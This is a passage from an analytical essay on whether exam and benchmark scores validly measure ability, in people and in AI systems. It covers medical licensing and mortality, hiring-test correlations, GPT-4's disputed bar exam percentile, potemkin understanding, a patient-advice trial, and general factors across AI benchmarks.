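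A later study by Norcini and other colleagues included graduates of American medical schools. According to USMLE's *New Study* (2023), it covers nearly 200,000 stays in Pennsylvania hospitals for five common conditions. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed these data to account for many patients sharing a doctor and many doctors sharing a hospital. Of the 150,907 patients in their analysis, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals, about 2.7% died in hospital. Each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 1% to 11%.

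Among patients at average risk, this is a difference between about 26.6 and 25.1 deaths per thousand. The effect is small partly because a patient's survival depends mostly on other things, such as age and severity of illness. In these data, differences between doctors accounted for only 5% of the variation in the risk of death and differences between hospitals for 12%, so no examination of doctors could predict deaths well. The score explains roughly 2% of the doctors' share, calculated by squaring its coefficient (0.06) and dividing by the remaining variance between doctors (0.20).

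The studies also can't prove that the knowledge behind a high score saves lives. Nobody can give doctors their scores at random, and those who score well may get jobs in hospitals with more nurses or better equipment, which Abulela and colleagues couldn't measure. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* similarly criticises the 2014 study for implying a causal effect without directly discussing causation. The British paper also found that doctors who did badly in postgraduate examinations were more likely to face sanctions later. The American reanalysis came from the organisation that develops the examination, so an independent replication with other data would be useful.

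Examination scores may still be more informative than the judgement of people who have worked with a doctor. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared these two measures among newly trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors were in the top quarter on the certification examination were about 8% less likely to die within a week than those whose doctors were in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors during training had no clear association with deaths.

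### What a correlation of 0.4 means

Psychologists who study hiring have much more evidence, because many employers have compared test scores with later ratings of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reanalyzed decades of this research and estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing an engine. An influential 1998 summary had put these correlations at 0.48 and 0.54. Sackett and colleagues conclude that the usual selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

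With a correlation of 0.4, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will perform, on average, 0.4 standard deviations better than the typical worker. If an employer compares two random applicants, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 63% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (These figures assume that both measures follow a normal distribution.) The score is weak evidence about one person, but an employer who hires hundreds of people a year will end up with a noticeably better workforce by using the test.

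A work sample predicts no better than a written test, even though it looks much more like the job. Case specificity may partly explain this, because a work sample usually contains only a few tasks.

Employers can only rate the people they hire, which lowers the correlation they observe. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 among all applicants, and a company hires the half with the highest scores. The standard deviation of scores among those it hires is then about 0.6 of what it was among the applicants. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is this ratio, the correlation among the people hired is

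u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

which comes to about 0.25. The test is as good as before, but the applicants with low scores, who would mostly have done worse, are missing from the data. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they often use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers overcorrected. Many of the original studies tested employees hired by other means, so their scores often varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. The size of the correction depends on u, the standard deviation of employees' scores divided by that of applicants' scores. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.40 if u is 0.6, but only 0.28 if u is 0.9. Some researchers think the revised estimates are now too low, because Sackett and colleagues apply no correction to most of these studies.

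Academic examinations usually have to support a narrower claim, that a student has learned what a course taught. Examiners can sample topics from the syllabus. People disagree much more about whether good students do well in later life. McClelland (1973) argued that aptitude tests predict school grades because the tests resemble schoolwork. Alfred Binet had taken many of his original test items from exercises in French classrooms. McClelland also wrote that students with top grades at Wesleyan University, where he had taught, were no more successful in their later occupations than those who had barely passed.

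Barrett (1991) objected that this was only personal experience. He cited a 1915 comparison at the same university, which found that the academically exceptional students were much more likely to achieve distinction later. The comparison is better evidence than one teacher's impression, though distinction isn't the same as competence, and good grades may have helped people into prominent careers whatever their ability.

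### Nevada's new lawyers

Researchers have studied the bar examination much less than medical tests. In 2021, a group in Nevada contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the state's examination between 2014 and early 2020 and had since gained admission. Of these, 524 (37%) took part. The researchers compared the lawyers' scores with ratings from supervisors, colleagues and judges, who used scales with examples of good and bad legal work. According to Nevada Lawyer (2023), the multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The results for the essays and practical tasks were similar, except that judges' ratings had a modest correlation with both.

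The study is reasonable evidence that among licensed lawyers, a few extra points on the examination don't indicate a better lawyer. Kane would have expected this, since he never claimed that the score ranks lawyers by quality. Nevada Lawyer concludes that the profession has relied on the examination by mistake, which is somewhat stronger than the study supports. The participants named their own raters, and few are likely to have picked someone who thought badly of their work. The results of Gray and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that ratings capture differences that matter to clients. Most importantly, the study doesn't include people who never passed, and the examination is supposed to keep those people out.

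However, under his defence almost no result could count against the examination, because scores needn't predict anything among those who pass, and nobody can observe how those who fail would practise. Some of the best evidence comes from occasions when a profession licenses people who haven't passed. The study by Tamblyn and colleagues included 52 doctors whom regulators had licensed without a pass in the clinical examination, while the new rules were coming in. That is too few for firm conclusions about how dangerous such doctors are.

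Critics also question whether medical licensing examinations add anything to the ones students have already passed. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* reviews research showing that people who do well at medical school also tend to do well in national licensing tests. If a licensing score predicted patients' outcomes only as well as a student's earlier marks did, the extra test would do little to protect the public, though it would still hold candidates from different schools to one standard.

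Better evidence may become available for lawyers. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to admit lawyers based on a portfolio, and criticises the bar examination for emphasising speed and memorisation. If some of the people admitted this way would have failed the examination, researchers could eventually compare their disciplinary records and the quality of their work with those of lawyers who passed it.

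## Whether a passed examination means the same for an AI system

The bar examination leaves out most of what lawyers do, and examiners can accept this because they already know a lot about the people who take it. Nobody tests whether a candidate can remember what a client said ten minutes ago, since practically everyone who could pass can do that. A pass is informative partly because the candidate is human and has also been through law school.

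An examination therefore supports a conclusion about untested abilities only with the help of a further premise, that candidates who pass usually have those other abilities too. People rarely state it because it is so plainly true of the usual candidates. Examiners rely on the probability

P(untested ability | pass, person)

whereas a claim about a language model needs

P(untested ability | pass, AI system)

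The first could be 95% and the second almost anything. Only evidence about AI systems can settle the second.

There are reasons to expect a pass to mean something different for an AI system than for a person. A student who can explain negligence has usually spent years reading and arguing about it, using the same memory they use for everything else. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text, which may well include old examination questions and their answers. It could know more law than any lawyer and still have gaps that no lawyer has. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about medicine. Doctors sit their board examinations at the end of medical school, so those who pass have a certain level of training, but a model's correct answers don't generally imply the same abilities. However, a model's abilities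 may be correlated in a different pattern, and a pass would still be informative once someone had worked out that pattern.

### The same score in two groups

Psychologists have long dealt with a milder version of this problem. A mathematics test full of long word problems measures mathematical ability in native English speakers, but in children who are still learning English, it also measures how well they read the language. Two children who are equally good at mathematics can then get different marks.

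A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying attribute in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the attribute, y is a particular level of it, g is the group, and F is the distribution of the answers, meaning how likely each set of answers is. The equation must hold at every level of the attribute and for every group. Once you know how much of the attribute someone has, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answers any better. The groups can still differ in their average level of the attribute.

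In practice, researchers usually check this with a factor model, which describes the answer to each item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer from someone whose attribute is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer changes when the attribute rises by one unit, and εᵢ is noise. Measurement invariance requires the intercepts, loadings and noise to be the same in both groups. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to be the same.

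Consider a hypothetical law examination with an expected score of 50 + 10ξ for people and 65 + 5ξ for language models, where ξ is the ability to reason about law. The models start higher, perhaps because they have memorised some answers, but their scores rise less with each unit of ability. A score of 70 then indicates an ability of 2 in a person but only 1 in a model. A score of 80 indicates an ability of 3 in both, and a score of 90 indicates 4 in a person and 5 in a model. So without invariance, judging a model's score by the human scale can overstate or understate its ability. A ten-point gap also represents one unit of ability between two people but two units between two models.

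A test without invariance can still be useful in the new group, but someone has to estimate the intercepts and loadings again for that group. Even perfect invariance would show only that the examination measures legal reasoning equally well in people and models. The inference from a pass also assumes that legal reasoning goes with remembering a client's instructions, which could be true of people but not of models.

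### GPT-4 takes a personality test

Sühr and colleagues compared loadings for people and GPT-4 on the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire in which people rate how well 60 statements describe them. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should measure open-mindedness and none of the other four traits. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. The researchers gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, with a setting that makes its answers vary, and got a loading of 0.25, hardly more than the statement's loading of 0.24 on neuroticism. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation among people and about 6% for GPT-4. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

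This is decent evidence that the questionnaire doesn't work for GPT-4 as it does for people, but a hundred runs of one model are a strange population. People's answers differ partly because some people are more open-minded than others, while one model's runs differ because its word choice is partly random. Even a model with a stable personality might therefore show only noise, just as one person who filled in the questionnaire a hundred times might produce mostly noise. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that the test also failed when they had the model play different characters.

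The opposite mistake is also possible. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as stand-ins for human respondents in workplace psychology surveys. It used Tucker's φ, which measures how closely two sets of factor loadings resemble each other. Researchers conventionally treat a value of 0.85 as a sign of identical structure. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models showed no more resemblance than randomly shuffling the items could produce, even where the raw value passed 0.85. This can happen when all the items have similar loadings, because shuffling them then changes very little. The other 27 models did not fail this check, so some human patterns may carry over.

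Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first validating the test on models. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the monitor displays a number.

The name is too strong for the argument. Anyone can establish that a robot has no heart, but Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a language model has no personality. They show that people who read the scores as measures of personality lack evidence for that reading. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't establish that language models have no personality.

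Their complaint also applies better to personality tests than to examinations. Big Five questionnaires reverse the scoring of some statements, so a model that always gives the same answer can score near the middle of the 1 to 5 scale. Average human scores on the traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so such a model can look like an average person. Giving the same answer to every question would not pass the bar examination. A model that passes has done something difficult, although it may have done it differently from a person.

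A score can be good evidence of how well a model will do a task even if people and models share no trait. A pocket calculator gets sums right without anything like a person's mathematical ability, and a shopkeeper who has tried it on a few hundred sums can rely on it for the next one. But the calculator can't work out when a problem calls for multiplication, as a person who could multiply seven-digit numbers in their head almost certainly could.

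Sühr and colleagues accept much of this. They value benchmarks for comparing models and driving research, but object to reading the scores as measurements of intelligence. They add that model rankings tend to hold across tasks only when the models have trained on the same data. People and language models have not learned from the same data, so a model that outperforms people on one task may do worse than they do on a related one.

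### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

An AI system can have a tested ability but lack an untested one, even when both involve the same concept. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

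They begin with a formal account of why examinations work for people. A concept sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, so an interpretation of it is a function f that gives each example a 1 or a 0. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

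if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Anyone who interprets a concept in one of the ways humans do and answers all of its keystone questions correctly understands the concept completely. A system has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misinterprets the concept in other cases.

Take the haiku, a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables, and suppose people only ever interpret the rule in three ways:

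| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 3-3-3 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Yes | No | No |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One question is enough to test a person, because only someone with the correct rule will say that the 5-8-5 poem is not a haiku. But three poems allow 2³ = 8 patterns of yes-or-no answers, and four of those patterns reject the 5-8-5 poem. A system that could follow any of the eight might pass the test and be wrong about both other poems. Each further question halves the number of patterns that remain, so if there are thousands of possible poems, a short test would leave an astronomical number of patterns.

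Mancoridis and colleagues state that a keystone is valid for language models if models can hold exactly the same interpretations as people. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Models could misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, and the test would still work as long as each misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. They also grant that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of examination questions should score about 95% on further questions of the same kind; potemkins matter when the score is used to infer anything else.

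One study tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and treated a correct definition as an answer that would show understanding in a person. Seven models defined each concept, then judged whether an example fitted it, wrote an example under certain constraints, and edited one so that it did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum for signs of psychological biases.

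The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had the definition right, they still misjudged about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. (The paper reports the 28% as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing.) Models differed considerably, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%. Later answers were only modestly better when a model had to judge some examples correctly, as well as define the concept, to be credited with it.

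The study has no human comparison group, which weakens it a good deal. The researchers assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, and they give examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. But students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and sensible people disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. If people who had given correct definitions also misjudged 20% of the examples, a correct definition would not be reliable evidence of understanding in people either, and the models' errors would look much less strange. The experiment therefore shows that these models often couldn't use concepts they could define, but it is weaker evidence that people are different.

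A second experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or conflicting ideas. Each model wrote an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its example fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in only 1.5%. In a third test, models wrote new questions based on MMLU items, answered them and marked the answers, contradicting themselves 31% of the time on average. The researchers call this rate a lower bound on potemkins because each contradiction means that either the answer or the marking was wrong. This reasoning supports a lower bound on errors, but some of those errors could be slips by a model that understood the concept.

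The two measures of self-contradiction also give conflicting results. GPT-4o did far worse than o3-mini in the second test but better in the third (23% against 33%, where lower is better). Across the nine models in the paper's table, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to conclude much from a negative correlation, but we would expect a clearly positive one if both tests measured the same lack of understanding.

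The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated it with current ones. *CORE* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, but again with GPT-4o. When the model failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, it could usually still recite the concept, such as the Rational Root Theorem, correctly. This was an informal check without a published rate.

In a related study of newer models, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Ejaz, Peña and Herbold took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They expected models to accept nearly all the true definitions and miss many of the false ones. Instead, most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected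 many true ones. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to identify problems but accept the definition anyway.

This is a different mismatch from the one Mancoridis and colleagues described. Models of this generation write working software but judge definitions of software terms poorly. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because terse entries in a standard are easy to find fault with, and human experts might reject a few too. Still, the result makes it unlikely that odd combinations of strengths and weaknesses ended with the models of 2024.

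### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The best-known dispute about a model's examination result began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Tech Brew (2024) quotes the company as saying the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar examination. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had given GPT-4 all sections of the July 2022 examination and scored it at 297 out of 400. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, this exceeded even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

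A percentile describes a score relative to a group of people, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected to the group. The 90th percentile came from people who sat the examination in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were trying again, so the February candidates score well below candidates in general. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

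| Compared with | Whole examination | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | Near the 90th percentile | |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

GPT-4's bar exam score is 297 in every comparison. People who passed are the natural comparison for a claim that GPT-4 is better than most lawyers, and among them it was about average. The estimate for first-time candidates depends on several statistical assumptions, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that Katz and Bommarito reject Martínez's conclusion. But he is clearly right that February candidates were a poor group to choose.

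The essay results are more relevant to whether the examination works the same way for a model. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored near the middle of people who passed overall but ahead of only about 15% of them on essays, so it must have made up the difference on other parts of the examination. A client who heard only the total would probably picture someone who writes about as well as the average new lawyer. Time limits also affect people and models differently. People need two days for the examination, and their scores partly reflect speed and stamina. Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 needed six minutes.

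The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection, that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar questions. On its own, this also counts against human candidates, and Kane's answer was that the examination only has to test knowledge that safe practice requires. The objection is stronger against a model, because people who pass tend to bring other necessary qualities to the job, and someone would have to check whether the model has each of them.

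Sühr and colleagues give the example of a federal judge in Wyoming who in 2025 sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Very few people who know enough law to pass a law examination would invent a case and cite it to a judge, so examiners have had little reason to test for this. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and one incident can't show how often AI systems invent them, but it does show a kind of failure that an examination designed for people may overlook.

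GPT-4 is now several generations old, and none of these percentiles describes a current model. But even a perfect score on the bar examination wouldn't show how a model would handle a client's problem.

### Medical advice with a patient in the conversation

In medicine, researchers have compared examination questions with a more realistic task using the same models. Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema.

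The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
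| Alone, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant, mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone, chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants with a model did so in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one (plausible range 1.45 to 2.13). Participants with a model were right about what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance, in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not clearly different from the control group.

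A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, so many failures happened before the model had said anything useful. In a closer reading of 30 conversations, 16 participants had left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of those supplied more later. Participants then seem to have left roughly half of the useful suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

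Getting a worried person to mention the important symptom is a large part of a doctor's job. The written examination tests this skill poorly, but human candidates also learn it on the wards, and Canada tested it separately with people trained to play patients. The trial therefore illustrates well how the usual premise can fail. It doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done, since no group of participants chatted with one.

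Bean and colleagues also collected medical licensing questions on the same topics as their scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than they did with participants in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the question scores were largely uncorrelated with the participant results. Conversations with simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted the participant results only weakly. But the three models had broadly similar ability, so most of the differences in this comparison are between scenarios. The trial can't rule out that models with better examination scores also help patients more when compared across a wide range of weak and strong models.

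According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care. This seems right for the three models in the trial, but they all date from 2024, and a newer model may ask better questions and give firmer advice. The participants were also acting out an illness, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms either more or less carefully.

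The gap between how a system performs alone and how it performs in use also appears when the users are doctors rather than patients. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the system did better alone than the doctors did with its help. An examination tests a candidate who works alone, which is reasonable for a doctor who will make the decision. For a system that advises somebody else, the relevant result is how well the two perform together.

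### Validating examinations on AI systems

Someone who wants to use examinations for AI systems could check them the way psychologists check hiring tests, by giving the examination to many systems, measuring how well each one does in real use, and seeing whether those with higher scores do better. Jabbour and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as whether patients have to return to hospital, and comparing the same workplace with and without the system. They also suggest shadowing studies, in which staff can see a system's output but don't act on it.

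Shadowing also avoids the problem that people who fail a licensing examination never get to practise. A hospital can run a model on last year's cases without endangering anybody, even if the model failed the examination, so researchers can observe models across the full range from poor to excellent.

Researchers can also run experiments on AI systems that would be impossible with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can train models further on the test task so that all of them are equally prepared. Researchers could use the same method to test the examination itself, by checking whether extra training on bar questions also improves the contracts a model writes.

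Finding enough systems is harder. If researchers tested ten models and found a correlation of 0.4 between examination scores and results in use, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.8. The examination could then predict results in use well, or higher scores could go with worse results. With a hundred models, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.55. These intervals are valid only if the models are independent, and most aren't. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models when Sühr and colleagues wrote, but many were variations on a few originals. Researchers don't agree on what would count as a representative sample of models, or even on whether a model should count as one individual or as a whole population.

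A company that needs only one system can skip the examination and measure that system's results directly. This is more practical than it would be for doctors, because every copy of a model is the same and one careful trial covers them all. The examination becomes useful when the developer releases a new version and the company wants a quick indication of whether it is better. But the evidence linking scores to results comes from older models, and the new one may have learned to pass in a different way. So the company would have to repeat at least part of the trial, especially if the new version's score had risen much more than its results in use.

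## Whether results on many tests reveal one general ability

A narrow test can still be informative about a wide domain if scores on very different tests rise and fall together. Suppose the models that do best on chemistry questions nearly always do best at translation and programming too. You could then predict a model's other scores fairly well from its chemistry score, and it would matter much less that the test writers had picked chemistry for convenience. This is probably the best reply to Raji and colleagues, because it works even though benchmarks are finite and conveniently chosen, provided that AI systems' scores do rise and fall together.

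### Three tests and one factor

Psychologists developed factor analysis to find out whether a few hidden quantities could explain the correlations among many tests. The simplest version is the factor model that researchers use to check measurement invariance, with the hidden quantity now called g. If scores are in standard deviations from the average, the intercept is zero and

xᵢ = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

As before, λᵢ is the test's loading, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

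Imagine a large group of models whose scores correlate at 0.72 for chemistry and translation, 0.63 for chemistry and programming, and 0.56 for translation and programming. Multiplying the two correlations that involve chemistry and dividing by the third leaves the square of chemistry's loading:

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

Chemistry's loading is therefore 0.9, so translation's is 0.8 and programming's is 0.7. Squaring the loadings shows that g accounts for 81% of the variation in chemistry scores, 64% in translation and 49% in programming.

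Checking whether one factor is enough takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Suppose chemistry, translation and programming have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If a fourth test, mathematics, correlates at 0.54 with chemistry, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate at 0.48 with translation and 0.42 with programming. If its correlation with programming is 0.70 instead, mathematics and programming must share something that translation lacks.

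Many studies of AI systems use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In the three-test example, the first component captures 76% of the variation, although g accounts for only 65%, because the component also includes some variation specific to each test. The share also depends on the number of tests, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component captures 67% of the variation in three tests but only 52.5% in twenty.

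### Spearman's finding about people

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found this pattern in many populations, and that the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters. If the same were true of AI systems, the choice of benchmarks would hardly matter either.

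Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the brain's speed. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. If people had 1,000 unrelated small abilities and each test used a random 500, any two tests would share about 250, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find one general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book.

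Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. The summary is enough to predict results on a new test that resembles the old ones, but not to predict what will happen if someone trains one ability by itself.

### The same pattern in language models

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in 2023. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reviews three early studies and adds a fourth.

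| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 tasks | 0.56 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 benchmarks | | About 80% of all variation |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 0.73 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of tasks | 0.64 | 72% of shared variation |

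Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and knowledge, but the data didn't support the division. They found one factor that affected every benchmark and a narrower one for reading, writing and knowledge. Even so, they thought the results were evidence of achievement rather than intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one as a sign that factor analysis isn't ready for AI. According to the blog, the method works for people only because psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence.

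Ruan and colleagues aimed to make predictions rather than develop a theory. They reduced the seven benchmark scores to three components, then used weaker models' scores on those components to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. This is quite direct evidence for the reply to Raji and colleagues, because the predicted tasks were not used to produce the components.

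More recent benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch's notes on its method reverse these two figures. Either way, whether two benchmarks share a subject makes surprisingly little difference to how similarly they rank models.

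### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch has turned this agreement into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Benchmarks go out of date so fast that an old model and a new one often have no test in common. Ho and colleagues deal with this by assuming that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Every model has one capability, and every benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there.

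Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one, although nobody has compared them directly.

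Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The formula reproduces most of the scores well, but Ho and colleagues fitted it to those same scores. METR's time horizons provide a better check. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete about half the time. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This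 is a good result, but both capability and time horizon rise steadily over time, so a model's release date would probably also predict its time horizon fairly well.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value even if it excels in its field, and that developers can raise their models' values by training for the benchmarks in the index.

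Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result from a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captures about half the variation, and its largest weights are all positive. The second is barely distinguishable from chance. It gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The first component's share could be somewhat too high because Epoch filled in many missing scores with those of similar models.

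### Is the common factor just size?

Larger models do better at almost everything, so the general factor might simply reflect a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable values). Kearns argues that it largely does. He used data from a public leaderboard of open models, covering 19 groups of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, and larger models scored higher on it.

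Kearns then built the structured capabilities model. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, it treats each ability as partly a result of the tested model's size, and it relates ability to score by an S-shaped curve, as the Epoch index does. With this method he found three large factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first involved simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third keeping track of several steps. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion.

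His own results don't fully support this. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, so the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of equal size must therefore differ in something else that affects many tasks, perhaps the amount or quality of their training data.

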